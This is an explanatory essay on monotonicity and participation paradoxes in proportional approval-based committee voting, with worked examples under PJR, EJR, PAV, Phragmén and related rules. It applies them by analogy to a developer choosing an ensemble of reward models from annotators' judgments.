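# Can adding approving voters lower a group's representation? Monotonicity in proportional committee voting and in choosing a set of reward models

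## What is a proportional committee, and why compare reward models to its members?

In approval-based committee voting, a group chooses several winners at once. Each voter marks every candidate they find acceptable, without ranking them, and a rule turns these approval ballots into a committee of fixed size. A rule is proportional if every large enough group of like-minded voters gets a share of the committee that matches its size. Some proportional rules can give a group less representation when more people turn up and vote for its candidates, which is the opposite of what one would expect. A similar problem may arise when AI models are trained on human judgments.

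Suppose a developer employs 90 annotators, whose judgments of a chatbot's answers steer its training. Forty want cautious answers and fifty want direct ones. The developer keeps three reward models, which are learned functions that score answers, instead of imposing a single standard on everyone. Two of the three suit the cautious camp. The developer then recruits fifteen more annotators who want caution, which raises the camp's share of the pool from 44% to 52%, and selects three reward models again for the larger pool. Although the cautious camp has grown, only one of the three now suits it.

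The case is invented. Whether something like it can happen depends on how the developer picks the three reward models, and voting theorists have worked out the answer for many ways of picking a committee. To apply their results, we need to know how a reward model handles disagreement and what representation a group is entitled to on a committee.

### How one reward model settles a disagreement

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual training pipeline. An annotator sees a prompt with two candidate responses and picks the better one. From many such picks the developer fits a reward model r, usually on the Bradley–Terry assumption that response y beats response y′ with probability

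1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

Two responses with equal scores are each predicted to win half the time, and a response that scores one point higher than another is predicted to win about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted shares match the observed picks as closely as possible. A final stage then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

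The formula doesn't include the annotator's identity. This is harmless if all annotators share one standard and sometimes make mistakes in applying it. But a 60–40 split looks the same in the data whether it comes from careless mistakes or from two groups who want different things. As Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) complain in *Position*, standard methods fit the average preference and so treat human variation as noise.

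When the disagreement is real, the fitted scores amount to the outcome of a Borda count vote. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry training on pooled feedback ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank a concise answer first, a detailed one second and a cautious one last, while the other 40% rank detailed first, cautious second and concise last. The concise answer wins 60% of its comparisons against each rival, so its Borda score is 0.6. The detailed answer wins 40% of its comparisons against the concise one and all of them against the cautious one, so its score is the average, 0.7. The reward model therefore ranks the detailed answer first, although most annotators prefer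 the concise one. If the cautious answer were removed from the comparisons, the concise answer would lead by 0.6 to 0.4. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding that compromise should beat majority preference here, or that a third answer should affect how the other two are ranked.

The theorem describes an idealised learner that has access to the true split of opinion on every pair and can assign any score to each response. Real reward models are more constrained. The survey by Halpern and colleagues covers a result in which a reward model limited to a linear function of fixed features ranks two responses in the wrong order even though every annotator agrees on the right one. According to the survey, many developers also reduce each pair to its majority label before fitting. This produces a different voting rule, Copeland's, which scores each response by the number of majority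 contests it wins. Borda is therefore an approximation to what happens in practice, though reward models certainly do aggregate annotators' opinions in some way.

This can badly hurt a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The students who needed the information lose far more than the small amount the majority gains.

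Pooling also loses the information about who agrees with whom. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) constructs two populations that rate the same six language models. In the first, 60% of users rank the models in one order and 40% in the reverse order. In the second, ten equal groups each have a different order. The pooled head-to-head results are identical, so Bradley–Terry gives the same ranking for both populations. In the second population, the top three models in that ranking include every user's favourite. In the first, they are the three models that 40% of users like least. No method that uses only pooled head-to-head results can distinguish the two populations, but committee voting can, because it keeps each person's ballot whole.

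### What a committee owes its voters

With n voters and k seats, the quota is n/k, the number of voters per seat. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) starts from the intuition that each group of n/k voters deserves a representative if its members agree on a candidate. The obvious method, seating the k candidates with the most approvals, does not guarantee this. If 51% of voters approve one slate of k candidates and the rest approve another, the 51% take every seat.

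To claim more than one seat, a group needs more people and more agreement. For a whole number ℓ, a cohesive group is a set of at least ℓn/k voters who all approve at least ℓ common candidates. It has enough members to deserve ℓ seats and enough shared candidates to fill them. Three conditions protect such groups, in rising order of strength:

- Justified representation (JR) covers only the case ℓ = 1. In every group of n/k or more voters with a common candidate, at least one voter must approve a committee member.
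- Proportional justified representation (PJR) demands that every cohesive group have at least ℓ committee members who each enjoy the approval of someone in the group.
- Extended justified representation (EJR) demands that in every cohesive group at least one single voter approve ℓ or more committee members.

The survey *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) points out that JR alone is hardly a proportionality requirement, since it guarantees even a very large group only one seat. *Proportional Justified Representation* (Sánchez-Fernández, Elkind and colleagues, 2016) introduced PJR and a different kind of condition, perfect representation. A committee provides perfect representation if the n voters can be split into k equal blocks, each with its own committee member whom the whole block approves. If such a committee exists, the rule must choose one. The condition applies only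 when k divides n.

One profile of eight voters separates all four. It adds three candidates, x, y and z, with one supporter each, to an example from the same paper. There are four seats, so the quota is two.

| Voter | Approves |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, x |
| 2 | b, y |
| 3 | c, z |
| 4 | d |
| 5 | a, s, t |
| 6 | b, s, t |
| 7 | c, s, t |
| 8 | d, s, t |

Voters 5 to 8 all approve both s and t, and the four of them make up twice the quota, so they form a cohesive group with a claim to two seats.

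| Committee | JR | PJR | EJR | Perfect representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d, x, y, z | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| s, x, y, z | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| a, b, c, d | holds | holds | fails | holds |
| a, b, s, t | holds | holds | holds | fails |

The committee d, x, y, z violates JR because voters 5, 6 and 7 agree on s and t but have no approved member. Replacing d with s fixes this by giving each of them one. But s is the only member approved by any of voters 5 to 8, and PJR requires two. The committee a, b, c, d gives every voter exactly one approved member (voters 1 and 5 approve a, 2 and 6 approve b, and so on). Voters 5 to 8 together approve all four members, more than the two required, so PJR holds. EJR fails because none of these voters individually approves two members. The committee a, b, s, t satisfies EJR but leaves voters 3 and 4 with no approved member. EJR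 allows this because those two voters share no candidate.

Only the committee {a, b, c, d} provides perfect representation on this profile, because voter 4 approves only d, and x, y and z have too few supporters to fill a block of two voters. A rule that always provides perfect representation must therefore choose this committee, which violates EJR. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues proposed PJR because of this conflict, and proved that a perfectly representative committee always satisfies it. Each block holds n/k voters, so a group of ℓn/k voters must overlap with at least ℓ blocks, and each of those blocks is represented by a different committee member whom someone in the group approves.

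PJR achieves this compatibility by requiring less than EJR. In another example from the same paper, n voters elect n committee members. All of them approve the same n candidates, and each also approves one personal favourite whom nobody else supports. Electing the n personal favourites satisfies PJR but gives each voter only one approved member, whereas electing the shared candidates would give each voter n. EJR rules out such outcomes. When k divides n, EJR guarantees the members of a cohesive group an average of at least (ℓ − 1)/2 approved committee members each, while PJR guarantees no higher average than plain JR.

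### A floor under each group

PJR guarantees a group a minimum level of representation but does not protect anything the group holds above it. Dong and Peters (2026) write in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* that most proportionality notions share this aim of preventing underrepresentation. Their benchmark is an election among disjoint parties. If there are ten seats to fill, a party with 31% of the voters should get at least three, provided it runs that many candidates.

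Suppose the committee in the eight-voter profile changes from {a, b, s, t} to {s, t, x, y}. Voters 5 to 8 collectively approve all four members of the first committee but only two of the second, which is still the number of seats the group is owed. Voters 5 and 6 each drop from three approved members to two. Both committees satisfy PJR and even EJR, although the change looks like a poor trade because x and y have half the support of a and b.

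The developer's three reward models fit the same pattern if each camp approves exactly the models that suit it. With 90 annotators and three places, the quota is 30, so the cautious camp of 40 and the direct camp of 50 are each guaranteed one place. With 105 annotators, the quota is 35, and the cautious camp, now 55 members, is still short of the 70 it would need for a second guaranteed place. PJR therefore allows the developer's puzzling result, since it is satisfied by two cautious models and one direct model before the recruitment, and by one cautious model and two direct models afterwards.

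A group's floor never drops when it gains a voter who approves everything its members had in common. A group of s voters has a claim to at most ks/n seats, rounded down, and the new voter changes the fraction s/n to (s + 1)/(n + 1), which is at least as large. A rule that satisfies PJR can therefore take away only the seats the group held above its floor, but there may be many of those. PJR applies to each election separately, so preventing this loss requires a condition that compares two elections. *Monotonicity axioms in approval-based multi-winner voting rules* (Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus, 2019) formulates several such conditions, which require that winners who gain support keep their seats.

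A group can also easily lose this guarantee. If voter 7 stops approving s but still approves c and t, voters 5 to 8 have only t in common, so they no longer qualify for two seats. The committee s, x, y, z, which failed PJR before this change, now satisfies it, even though all four voters still approve t and t is not on the committee. Dong and Peters report that in both real and synthetic elections, ballots usually overlap too little for PJR and EJR to require much. A stricter variant, PJR+, rules out this committee. A committee violates PJR+ if all members of a group large enough for ℓ seats approve the same candidate outside the committee, and fewer than ℓ committee members are approved by anyone in the group.

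### Annotators as voters, reward models as candidates

In the comparison with AI training, the voters are annotators and the candidates are reward models, or more loosely the patterns of behaviour that reward models would encourage. The committee is the ensemble, a small set of reward models that the developer keeps side by side. An annotator approves a reward model if it scores responses in a way the annotator can accept.

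Researchers already work with ensembles of this kind, though they choose the set in quite different ways. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) define an ensemble as k reward functions with weights that add up to one. They want k to be small, partly because a small set is easier to train and deploy, and partly because tailoring a model to every individual could create echo chambers. Choosing the set resembles an election because the number of places is limited.

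Several papers draw a parallel with voting. The closest is *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which represents a reward function by its ranking of responses and studies how k rankings can stand in for those of n annotators. One of its conditions resembles PJR: if at least tn/k annotators rank the same set of responses on top, at least t of the k output rankings must do so too. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a personal reward model to each annotator and treats these models as potential members of a jury. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) considers seats filled over time. Annotators rank responses to a series of prompts, and one response wins each round. If a quarter of the annotators agree with one another in twelve rounds, they should have an acceptable winner in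 at least three. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) cites JR and EJR as background for treating groups of annotators in proportion to their size.

The parallel between committees and reward models is an analogy that needs testing, and it is weak in a few places. A theorem about committees may therefore not hold for reward models.

Annotators usually compare or rank responses, so somebody must decide what counts as approval. Hazon and colleagues point out that one annotator may find the second-best response nearly as good as the best while another can accept only the best, and that no single cutoff need suit everyone. A developer might count an annotator as approving each reward model that agrees with at least 80% of that annotator's choices. Raising the threshold to 95% shrinks the ballots, so groups have fewer approved models in common and PJR requires less. If the threshold is low enough, every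 annotator approves every model and any ensemble satisfies PJR. The same annotators can therefore appear well or badly represented depending on the threshold the developer chooses, even though their opinions haven't changed.

The value of a seat depends on how the developer uses the ensemble. If each user picks the model they like best, one acceptable model is enough, and a camp that drops from two to one may hardly notice. If the system instead draws a reward model at random for each request, according to the weights, losing one of two acceptable models can halve the share of requests that the camp finds well answered. A camp can also keep all its models and still lose representation when their weights fall, which can't happen in a committee because each member holds one seat.

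The comparison between elections and reward models is weakest when it comes to the list of candidates. In an election, the list exists before anyone votes, and a cohesive group can be represented only by candidates on it, so PJR guarantees nothing to a group whose preferred reward model nobody has trained. Reward models are also trained on the annotators' own judgments. The voting theorems assume that a new voter adds a ballot without changing the candidates. Fifteen new annotators who want caution add fifteen ballots, but if the developer retrains on their comparisons, they may also change every reward model on the list.

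## In what senses can added support lower a group's representation?

Suppose, as the voting theorems do, that the list of reward models stays fixed. A complaint that extra support has cost a group representation could still refer to any of four events:

- A new voter approves a winner, and that winner loses its seat.
- An existing voter starts to approve a winner, and that winner loses its seat.
- A new voter gets fewer approved committee members than by staying away.
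- Like-minded people join a group, and someone who already belonged to it gets fewer approved members than before.

A rule can prevent some of these and allow others. The earliest work dealt with the fate of a single candidate.

### One candidate gains support

In his work on proportional elections in the 1890s, the Swedish mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén treated each seat as a load of 1 shared by the winner's supporters, and looked for committees that spread the load evenly. *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* (Janson 2016) describes a version that Phragmén considered and rejected. It splits each winner's load equally among everyone who approves that winner, and fills the seats one at a time, keeping the sum of the voters' squared loads as small as possible at each step. In the following two-seat example, twenty voters who approved only A decide to approve B as well.

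| Ballot | Voters before | Voters after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1155 | 1135 |
| B | 885 | 885 |
| C | 900 | 900 |
| A and B | 45 | 65 |
| A and C | 100 | 100 |

A wins the first seat both times. B wins the second seat before the change but loses it to C afterwards, although B has gained twenty approvals and C none. The twenty voters already carry a share of A's load, and approving B gives them an equal share of B's load too, so electing B now distributes the load less evenly.

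Phragmén therefore gave up equal splitting and let a winner's supporters divide the load in whatever way made total loads most even. In 1896 he proved that, under this rule, a winning candidate who gains approvals still wins if nothing else changes, whether the approvals come from newcomers who approve nobody else or from existing voters who add the candidate to their ballots.

Supporters of a group usually approve several of its candidates, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover several candidates gaining support together. *The method of Eneström and Phragmén for parliamentary elections* (2019) notes that Phragmén's step-by-step method provides this guarantee for individual candidates but not for party lists.

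### Several candidates gain support

Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus extended the condition from one winner to any set G of winners. In the version with added voters, a new voter approves everyone in G and nobody else. In the version with fixed voters, an existing voter who approved nobody in G adds all of G to their ballot. Strong support monotonicity requires every member of G to keep their seat, while weak support monotonicity requires only that at least one does. Neither requires the whole committee to stay the same, because extra support for some winners may reasonably hurt the others.

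A rule may return several tied winning committees, so the definition has two parts. If some winning committee contained all of G before the change, some winning committee must contain all of G afterwards. If every winning committee contained all of G before, every winning committee must contain all of G afterwards. Without the second part, extra support could turn a certain winner into a tied one. The weak version keeps both "if" clauses but replaces "all of G" with "at least one member of G" in what must hold afterwards.

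When G contains a single candidate, the strong and weak conditions are equivalent. If the set of voters is also fixed, this special case is called candidate monotonicity. *The Maximin Support Method* (2016) notes that weak support monotonicity is, despite its name, slightly more demanding than the usual single-candidate condition. Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus show the difference with a deliberately odd rule, under which a candidate gains a point for each ballot that names only that candidate and loses a point for each ballot that also names others. A new voter who approves one winner and nobody else helps that winner, but a new voter who approves two winners harms both and may unseat them.

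The weak version may also fail to protect either of two approved candidates when several people join. Suppose a and b both hold seats, and a newcomer approves exactly those two. The weak version allows b to lose its seat. If a second newcomer then casts the same ballot, the condition no longer applies, because b is not a winner, and a may lose its seat too. Under the strong version, a and b both keep their seats after each such newcomer, so they keep them however many join.

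Adding a voter who approves G is the same as adding an empty ballot and then adding G to it. So if empty ballots never affect a rule's result and the rule satisfies the fixed-voter version, it also satisfies the added-voter version. But under some proportional rules an empty ballot can change the result, because it raises the number of voters per seat. Monroe's rule, which assigns each committee member an equal share of the voters, satisfies the weak version for fixed voters but fails it for added voters.

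The converse is false, because an existing voter may already approve other winners. Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus give an example with proportional approval voting, a rule that maximises a total score and satisfies the strong version for added voters. Four candidates hold the four seats, and one voter approves two of them. When this voter adds the other two to the ballot, three of the four lose their seats. The one who remains is newly approved, so this outcome satisfies the weak version for fixed voters. But the voter now approves only one committee member, and would have approved all four if the committee had stayed the same.

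### A newcomer would do better to stay away

Support monotonicity is about candidates keeping their seats. *Participation Incentives in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Bullinger, Dong and colleagues, 2023) studies voters' incentives to take part. It assumes that a voter prefers whichever committee contains more of the candidates they approve. A rule satisfies participation if no voter can get a result they prefer by abstaining.

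If a rule picks a single committee and fails strong support monotonicity with added voters, it also fails participation. In such a failure, a new voter approves only candidates who would win without that vote, and voting causes at least one of them to lose a seat. The voter therefore ends up with fewer approved members on the committee than if they had not voted.

When committees tie, a violation of strong support monotonicity doesn't always leave the newcomer clearly worse off. Bullinger and colleagues say that a voter prefers one set of tied committees to another if every committee in the first is at least as good as every committee in the second, and some committee in the first is better than some committee in the second. Suppose {a, b} and {c, d} tie, a newcomer approves a and b, and {a, c} becomes the only winning committee. This violates strong support monotonicity, since a and b no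 longer share a winning committee. Before the newcomer voted, one tied committee had two members they approve and the other had none. Now the winning committee has one, and neither outcome is preferred under this definition. If a and b had been certain to win, the newcomer would clearly have lost by voting.

A rule can satisfy strong support monotonicity with added voters and still fail participation, because support monotonicity doesn't cover newcomers who approve a losing candidate. The odd rule described earlier is an example when there is only one seat. Support monotonicity then covers only ballots that approve the winner alone, and such a ballot gives the winner a point. Suppose two voters approve only a and one voter approves only c, so a wins by two points to one. A newcomer who approves both a and b takes a point from a, which creates a tie with c. If the newcomer had not voted, a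 would have been certain to win.

This gap matters for annotators, who may well approve several reward models that the developer doesn't select. A similar gap exists in single-winner elections. *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021) explains that participation in those elections covers newcomers who prefer the current winner to its replacement but don't rank it first, so their ballots may help its rivals. The paper also notes that "no-show paradox" first meant a narrower failure, and that the economist Hervé Moulin later applied the name to violations of participation.

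Bullinger and colleagues also define group participation, which requires that no group of voters can abstain together and leave every member at least as well off and at least one better off. The condition compares results only for the people who decide together whether to vote, so despite its name, it doesn't protect the group that newcomers join or anyone else who was already voting. It also allows one newcomer to lose by voting if another gains.

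### Earlier members lose when others join

If the newcomer and an earlier member cast identical ballots, they gain and lose together, so participation protects both. Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, lists the failure of this protection in single-winner elections as the twin paradox, in which two voters with the same preferences do better if one stays home.

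The developer's example is of this kind if everyone in the cautious camp approves the same reward models. Fifteen people join, and the number of approved models in the ensemble falls from two to one. If they joined one at a time and the developer selected three models after each arrival, the number would have to fall at some point, and the person who joined then would have done better to stay away.

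When ballots overlap but are not identical, a new voter joining a group can reduce the earlier members' representation without losing any of their own. An election that Janson takes from work by Xavier Mora and Maria Oliver, with one extra ballot added, shows this for Phragmén's step-by-step method. It has three seats and 52 voters.

| Voters | Approve | Approved members before | Approved members after |
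|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A1, A2 | 2 | 1 |
| 21 | A1, A2, B | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | C | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | B, C | 1 | 2 |

The winners are A1, A2 and C. A new voter then approves only A1, and the winners become A1, B and C. The ten voters who approve only A1 and A2 now have one approved winner instead of two. This violates neither participation nor support monotonicity, because the new voter has one approved winner with or without voting, and A1 keeps its seat.

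Whether the group has lost representation depends on whether we measure it for the group as a whole or for each voter separately, a distinction Dong and Peters make. The 31 voters who approve both A1 and A2 collectively approve two committee members before the change (A1 and A2) and two afterwards (A1 and B). PJR is based on this collective count, so by that measure the group's representation does not decline. But the average number of committee members each voter approves falls from 2 to about 1.7, because the ten voters who do not approve B go from two approved members to one.

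Extra support can also leave a group underrepresented even when it loses no seats. In an example by Dong and Peters, four voters fill six seats. Voters 1 and 2 both approve c1 and c2, and voter 1 also approves c3. The committee contains c1 and c3, and the other two voters approve the remaining four members. Voters 1 and 2 make up half the electorate, but they agree on only two candidates, so PJR guarantees them two seats. If voter 2 also approves c3, the two voters agree on three candidates, and PJR guarantees them three seats. The same committee then violates PJR, even though voter 2 approves more of its members than before. A rule that satisfies PJR must therefore choose a different committee.

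### When does losing one seat matter?

Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus argue that the right condition depends on the purpose of the election. They regard the weak versions as desirable in almost every election, since elections should select candidates with high support. They think the strong versions matter most when the aim is excellence, as in shortlisting the best job applicants, because further support for an applicant who already belongs on the list is no reason to remove them.

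They consider the weak versions enough if the aim is diversity. Their example is an airline choosing films for a flight, where each passenger needs only one film they like. They argue that if two selected films gain support and one is dropped, the supporters still have the other, and the free place can go to a film for passengers who had nothing to watch.

This argument works only for passengers who like both films. Suppose ten passengers like only film a, ten others like only film b, and a newcomer likes both. The weak version allows the airline to drop film a, which leaves ten passengers with no film they like. The airline may still have a good reason to drop it if the replacement serves more than ten people who previously had no film they liked. But the weak version doesn't require this, so it doesn't by itself guarantee that the supporters of the two films remain satisfied.

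The two authors distinguish two aims of proportional representation. The first, as in a parliament, is that each voter should have a representative they approve, and each representative should stand for the same number of voters. They consider the weak versions enough for this aim too. The second is to give large cohesive groups several members that each person in the group approves. Their example is an academic department inviting researchers to give seminars, where someone who attends the whole series cares about more than one speaker. They think the weak versions require too little in this case. They also think the strong versions may require too much, because a voter whose group deserves ℓ seats might add more than ℓ winners to the ballot, and the strong versions would protect all of them.

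Suppose a department of 40 people invites four speakers, and a group of 20 has a claim to two of them. If a member of the group adds three of the invited speakers to their ballot, the strong version requires that all three stay invited. This is more than proportionality guarantees the group, but the three were already invited, and their extra support gives nobody else a new claim.

A better case for removing a speaker depends on why the ballot changed. If the voter has come to like more of the speakers, the existing programme now serves that person better, which is some reason for a rule that evens out representation to move a slot to people who like fewer of the chosen speakers. If the voter has only given a fuller account of unchanged tastes, nobody is better or worse served than before, and the group loses a speaker because one of its members was more candid. The ballots are identical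 in both cases, so the rule can't treat them differently. Lowering the approval threshold for reward models is like the second case, since it lengthens ballots without changing the underlying preferences.

Another reason to care less about the seats themselves is that leaving out a reward model isn't unfair to it. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* treats candidate monotonicity as a matter of fairness to candidates, and says that it should not be a concern when the candidates are inanimate objects. If the developer replaces one cautious model with a near-duplicate that the whole cautious camp also approves, the camp loses nothing, even though the original model has lost its seat.

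The annotators can still lose representation, though, so the number of approved models each of them has is a better measure here than whether a particular model stays in the ensemble. If each user chooses one model, the ensemble resembles the airline's films, and a fall from two approved models to one may matter little. If the system draws models at random, the ensemble is more like the seminar series, where every loss matters.

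## What is guaranteed when the committee maximises an overall score?

Many committee rules give every possible committee a score and choose the one that scores best. If the score is a sum with one term for each voter, newcomers can't lower their own combined score by voting. Two well-known rules, Monroe's and max-Phragmén, don't score committees this way, and under both a newcomer can end up worse off by supporting current winners.

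### Four ways to score a committee

- Proportional approval voting (PAV), which the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, gives a committee 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/j points for a voter who approves j of its members. The first approved member is worth a full point, the second half a point, and so on.
- The Chamberlin–Courant rule gives a committee one point for each voter who approves at least one member. Further approved members add nothing.
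- Monroe's rule assigns each voter to one committee member and counts the voters who approve the member assigned to them. All members must have the same number of voters, give or take one.
- Max-Phragmén lets each member's supporters divide its load of 1 in any proportions, and picks the committee that keeps the highest load on any voter as low as possible.

*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* applies all four to an example in which an academic society elects a steering committee of four. Of the twelve voters, three approve a and b, three approve a and c, two approve a and d, and one approves b, c and f. Of the remaining three, one approves only e, one only f and one only g.

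PAV elects a, b, c and f, with about 13.8 points, but leaves two voters without an approved member. Chamberlin–Courant elects a, e, f and g, which gives all twelve voters an approved member, although e and g have only one supporter each.

That committee does badly under Monroe's rule. Each member must represent exactly three voters, so member a can represent only three of its eight supporters, and only seven voters have an assigned member they approve. Six other committees tie with ten such voters each, including the committee of a, b, c and e.

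Under max-Phragmén, electing e would put a load of 1 on one voter. The committees {a, b, c, f} and {a, b, c, d} both keep the highest load down to 1/2. A common refinement, leximax, breaks such ties by comparing the next-highest loads in turn until they differ. It chooses {a, b, c, f}, whose third-highest load is 3/8, compared with 3/7 for {a, b, c, d}.

### Why newcomers do well out of a sum

Suppose that committee W wins before some newcomers arrive and W′ wins afterwards. Write s for the total score from the existing voters and t for the total score from the newcomers. Each committee was the best of its time, so

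s(W) ≥ s(W′)

s(W′) + t(W′) ≥ s(W) + t(W).

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the s terms gives t(W′) ≥ t(W), which means the newcomers' total score for the new committee is at least as high as for the old one.

The argument requires only that the score be a sum over people and that the existing terms stay the same when someone joins. It doesn't depend on proportionality or the shape of the score, so it also covers some of the losses that developers minimise in training.

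Under PAV, a voter's score rises with each approved member on the committee. A single newcomer therefore gets at least as many approved members by voting as by abstaining, whichever tied committee the organiser picks. The same is true of each newcomer when several arrive with identical ballots, because their total score is one person's score multiplied by their number. Any existing voter who cast that same ballot also has at least as many approved members after the newcomers vote as before.

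This rules out the developer's puzzling result if each camp approves exactly the reward models that suit it. With 40 cautious and 50 direct annotators, PAV compares

- one cautious and two direct models: 40 × 1 + 50 × 1.5 = 115
- two cautious and one direct model: 40 × 1.5 + 50 × 1 = 110

and the direct camp gets two of the three places. After fifteen more cautious annotators join, the totals are 130 and 132.5, and the cautious camp goes from one model to two.

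The guarantee is weaker under Chamberlin–Courant, because only a voter's first approved member adds to the score. A newcomer who would have had an approved member without voting will still have one after voting. But if committees tie and the organiser draws lots, the newcomer may end up with one approved member instead of the two they would have had without voting. A fixed order for breaking ties prevents this.

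Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus prove a result for a broader class, which they call counting rules. Under these rules, a voter's score for a committee may depend on how many of its members the voter approves and how many candidates the voter approves in total, as long as a committee with more approved members never gets a lower score. The class includes PAV, Chamberlin–Courant and ordinary approval voting, which seats the candidates with the most approvals. It also includes satisfaction approval voting, in which each voter divides one point equally among the candidates they approve.

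Every counting rule satisfies strong support monotonicity with added voters, so a new voter who approves only current winners can't unseat any of them. The new ballot gives the current committee the highest score it can give any committee, so no other committee can gain more, and none that was behind can catch up. The whole committee therefore still has the top score, including the members the new voter doesn't approve, which is more than the condition requires.

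Bullinger and colleagues prove that all these rules also satisfy group participation. Most of the proof follows from the two inequalities. Suppose a group benefited from abstaining. Then each voter in the group would approve at least as many members of the committee that wins without the group as of the one that wins with it, and the group's total score for the first committee would be at least as high. By the inequalities, it can't be higher, so the two totals are equal. The same committees therefore win with and without the group, and nobody gains by abstaining.

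This protects the newcomers' total, but not each newcomer. For example, suppose a has two approvals and b has one in an election for one seat. Four newcomers then join, one approving a and three approving b, so b wins by four to three. The newcomers' total rises from one to three, but the one who approves a would have been better off if none of the four had voted, because a would have won.

Finding the best committee under PAV is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large election. If the organiser accepts a committee within ε points of the best both times, the same addition gives t(W′) ≥ t(W) − 2ε, so the newcomers together can lose at most 2ε points. Filling the seats one at a time is a popular shortcut, but it does not preserve the guarantee.

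### Is the sum essential?

A rule that maximises a sum over voters is also consistent. If two separate electorates would each elect the same committee, the combined electorate elects it too, and any committee that ties with it must also have won in both.

Consistency alone explains much of the protection. It means that a committee that wins in two separate electorates also wins when they vote together. Under a counting rule, a new voter who approves some of the current winners and nobody else would, voting alone, elect any committee that contains those winners, including the current one. The current committee therefore still wins when the new voter joins the old electorate.

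*Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (2017) studies rules that rank all committees instead of only naming the winners. It proves that, among these, the counting rules are exactly the ones that satisfy consistency and three milder conditions: the names of voters and candidates don't matter, approved candidates are no worse than unapproved ones, and a large enough majority gets its way.

A rule can also protect newcomers' candidates without adding up scores. Minimax approval voting counts the candidates on which a ballot and a committee disagree, and picks the committee whose largest disagreement with any voter is smallest. Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus show that it satisfies the strong condition with added voters. If a newcomer approves only winners, no other committee of the same size disagrees less with their ballot than the current one does, so adding the ballot can't give another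 committee an advantage. But the outcome depends only on the largest disagreement, and the rule fails even justified representation. Of the rules they examine that satisfy PJR, only PAV satisfies the strong condition with added voters.

### Earlier supporters can still lose

The two inequalities don't cover people who were already voting. In an invented one-seat election, for example, five voters cast the ballots {c, e}, {e}, {e}, {d} and {d}, and e wins with three approvals. Two newcomers then approve c and d.

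| Candidate | Approvals before | Approvals after |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 3 |
| d | 2 | 4 |
| e | 3 | 3 |

The seat moves from e to d, so the newcomers gain an approved member. The first voter, who agrees with them about c, goes from one approved member to none.

With a single seat, PAV and Chamberlin–Courant both count approvals, so neither prevents this. Support monotonicity doesn't apply, because the newcomers approve nobody who was winning. PJR doesn't help either, because c has only three supporters and a group needs seven voters to claim the only seat.

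The loss happened because the newcomers also approved d, a losing candidate whom the first voter doesn't like. If they had approved only current winners, a counting rule would have kept the whole committee, so no earlier voter would have lost anything. Annotators are unlikely to approve only winners, because they don't know which reward models the developer will select.

This outcome is hard to call a flaw in the rule. Protecting the first voter would require keeping e, which has three approvals, over d, which has four, or electing c, which also has three. When a group's members agree on one candidate but disagree on others, a new member won't necessarily help every existing member.

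### When an existing voter adds names

If an existing voter adds some winners to their ballot, the two inequalities still hold, but they now compare the changes in that voter's score. The new committee must gain at least as many points from the added approvals as the old one does. This protects the voter only if gaining more points means gaining more approved members, which is often not the case.

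Chamberlin–Courant shows the problem most plainly. In an example by Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus, thirteen voters fill three seats.

| Voters | Approve | Approved member in {a, b, c} | Approved member in {b, d, e} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | a or c, together with d or e (two voters for each pair) | yes | yes |
| 2 | b | yes | yes |
| 2 | a | yes | no |
| 1 | d | no | yes |

The committee {a, b, c} wins at first because it leaves out one voter and its rival leaves out two. Then the two voters who approved only a also approve b and c. Since b is on both committees, the rival now represents these two voters as well. It leaves nobody out and wins, so a and c lose their seats even though c gained support and a lost none. Each of the two voters now has one approved member, where the old committee would have given them three. The rule counts one approved member the same as three, so the rival scores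 higher because it also represents the voter {a, b, c} left out.

PAV does value a second and third member, but less than the first, which is enough to cause the same failure. In the earlier example, where a voter adds two winners to their ballot and three of the four then lose their seats, the election has 131 voters.

| Voters | Approve | Points for {c1, c2, c3, c4} | Points for {c4, c5, c6, c7} |
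|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | one of c1–c3 and one of c5–c7 (three voters for each pair) | 27 | 27 |
| 100 | c4 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | c1, c2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | c1, c2, c3 | 1.83 | 0 |
| 2 | c5, c6 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | 130.33 | 130 |

The first committee initially wins by a third of a point. The voter who approves c1 and c2 then also approves c3 and c4. Under the first committee, this voter goes from two approved members to four, which adds 1/3 + 1/4, or about 0.58 points. Under the second, the voter goes from no approved members to one, c4, which adds a full point. The totals become 130.92 and 131, so the second committee wins.

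If a new voter had cast a ballot for c3 and c4, the first committee would have gained 1.5 points and the second only 1, so the first would have stayed ahead. It loses when the same two approvals come instead from a voter who already had two approved members. For a developer who uses PAV, recruiting annotators is therefore safer in this respect than lowering the approval threshold, which lengthens existing ballots.

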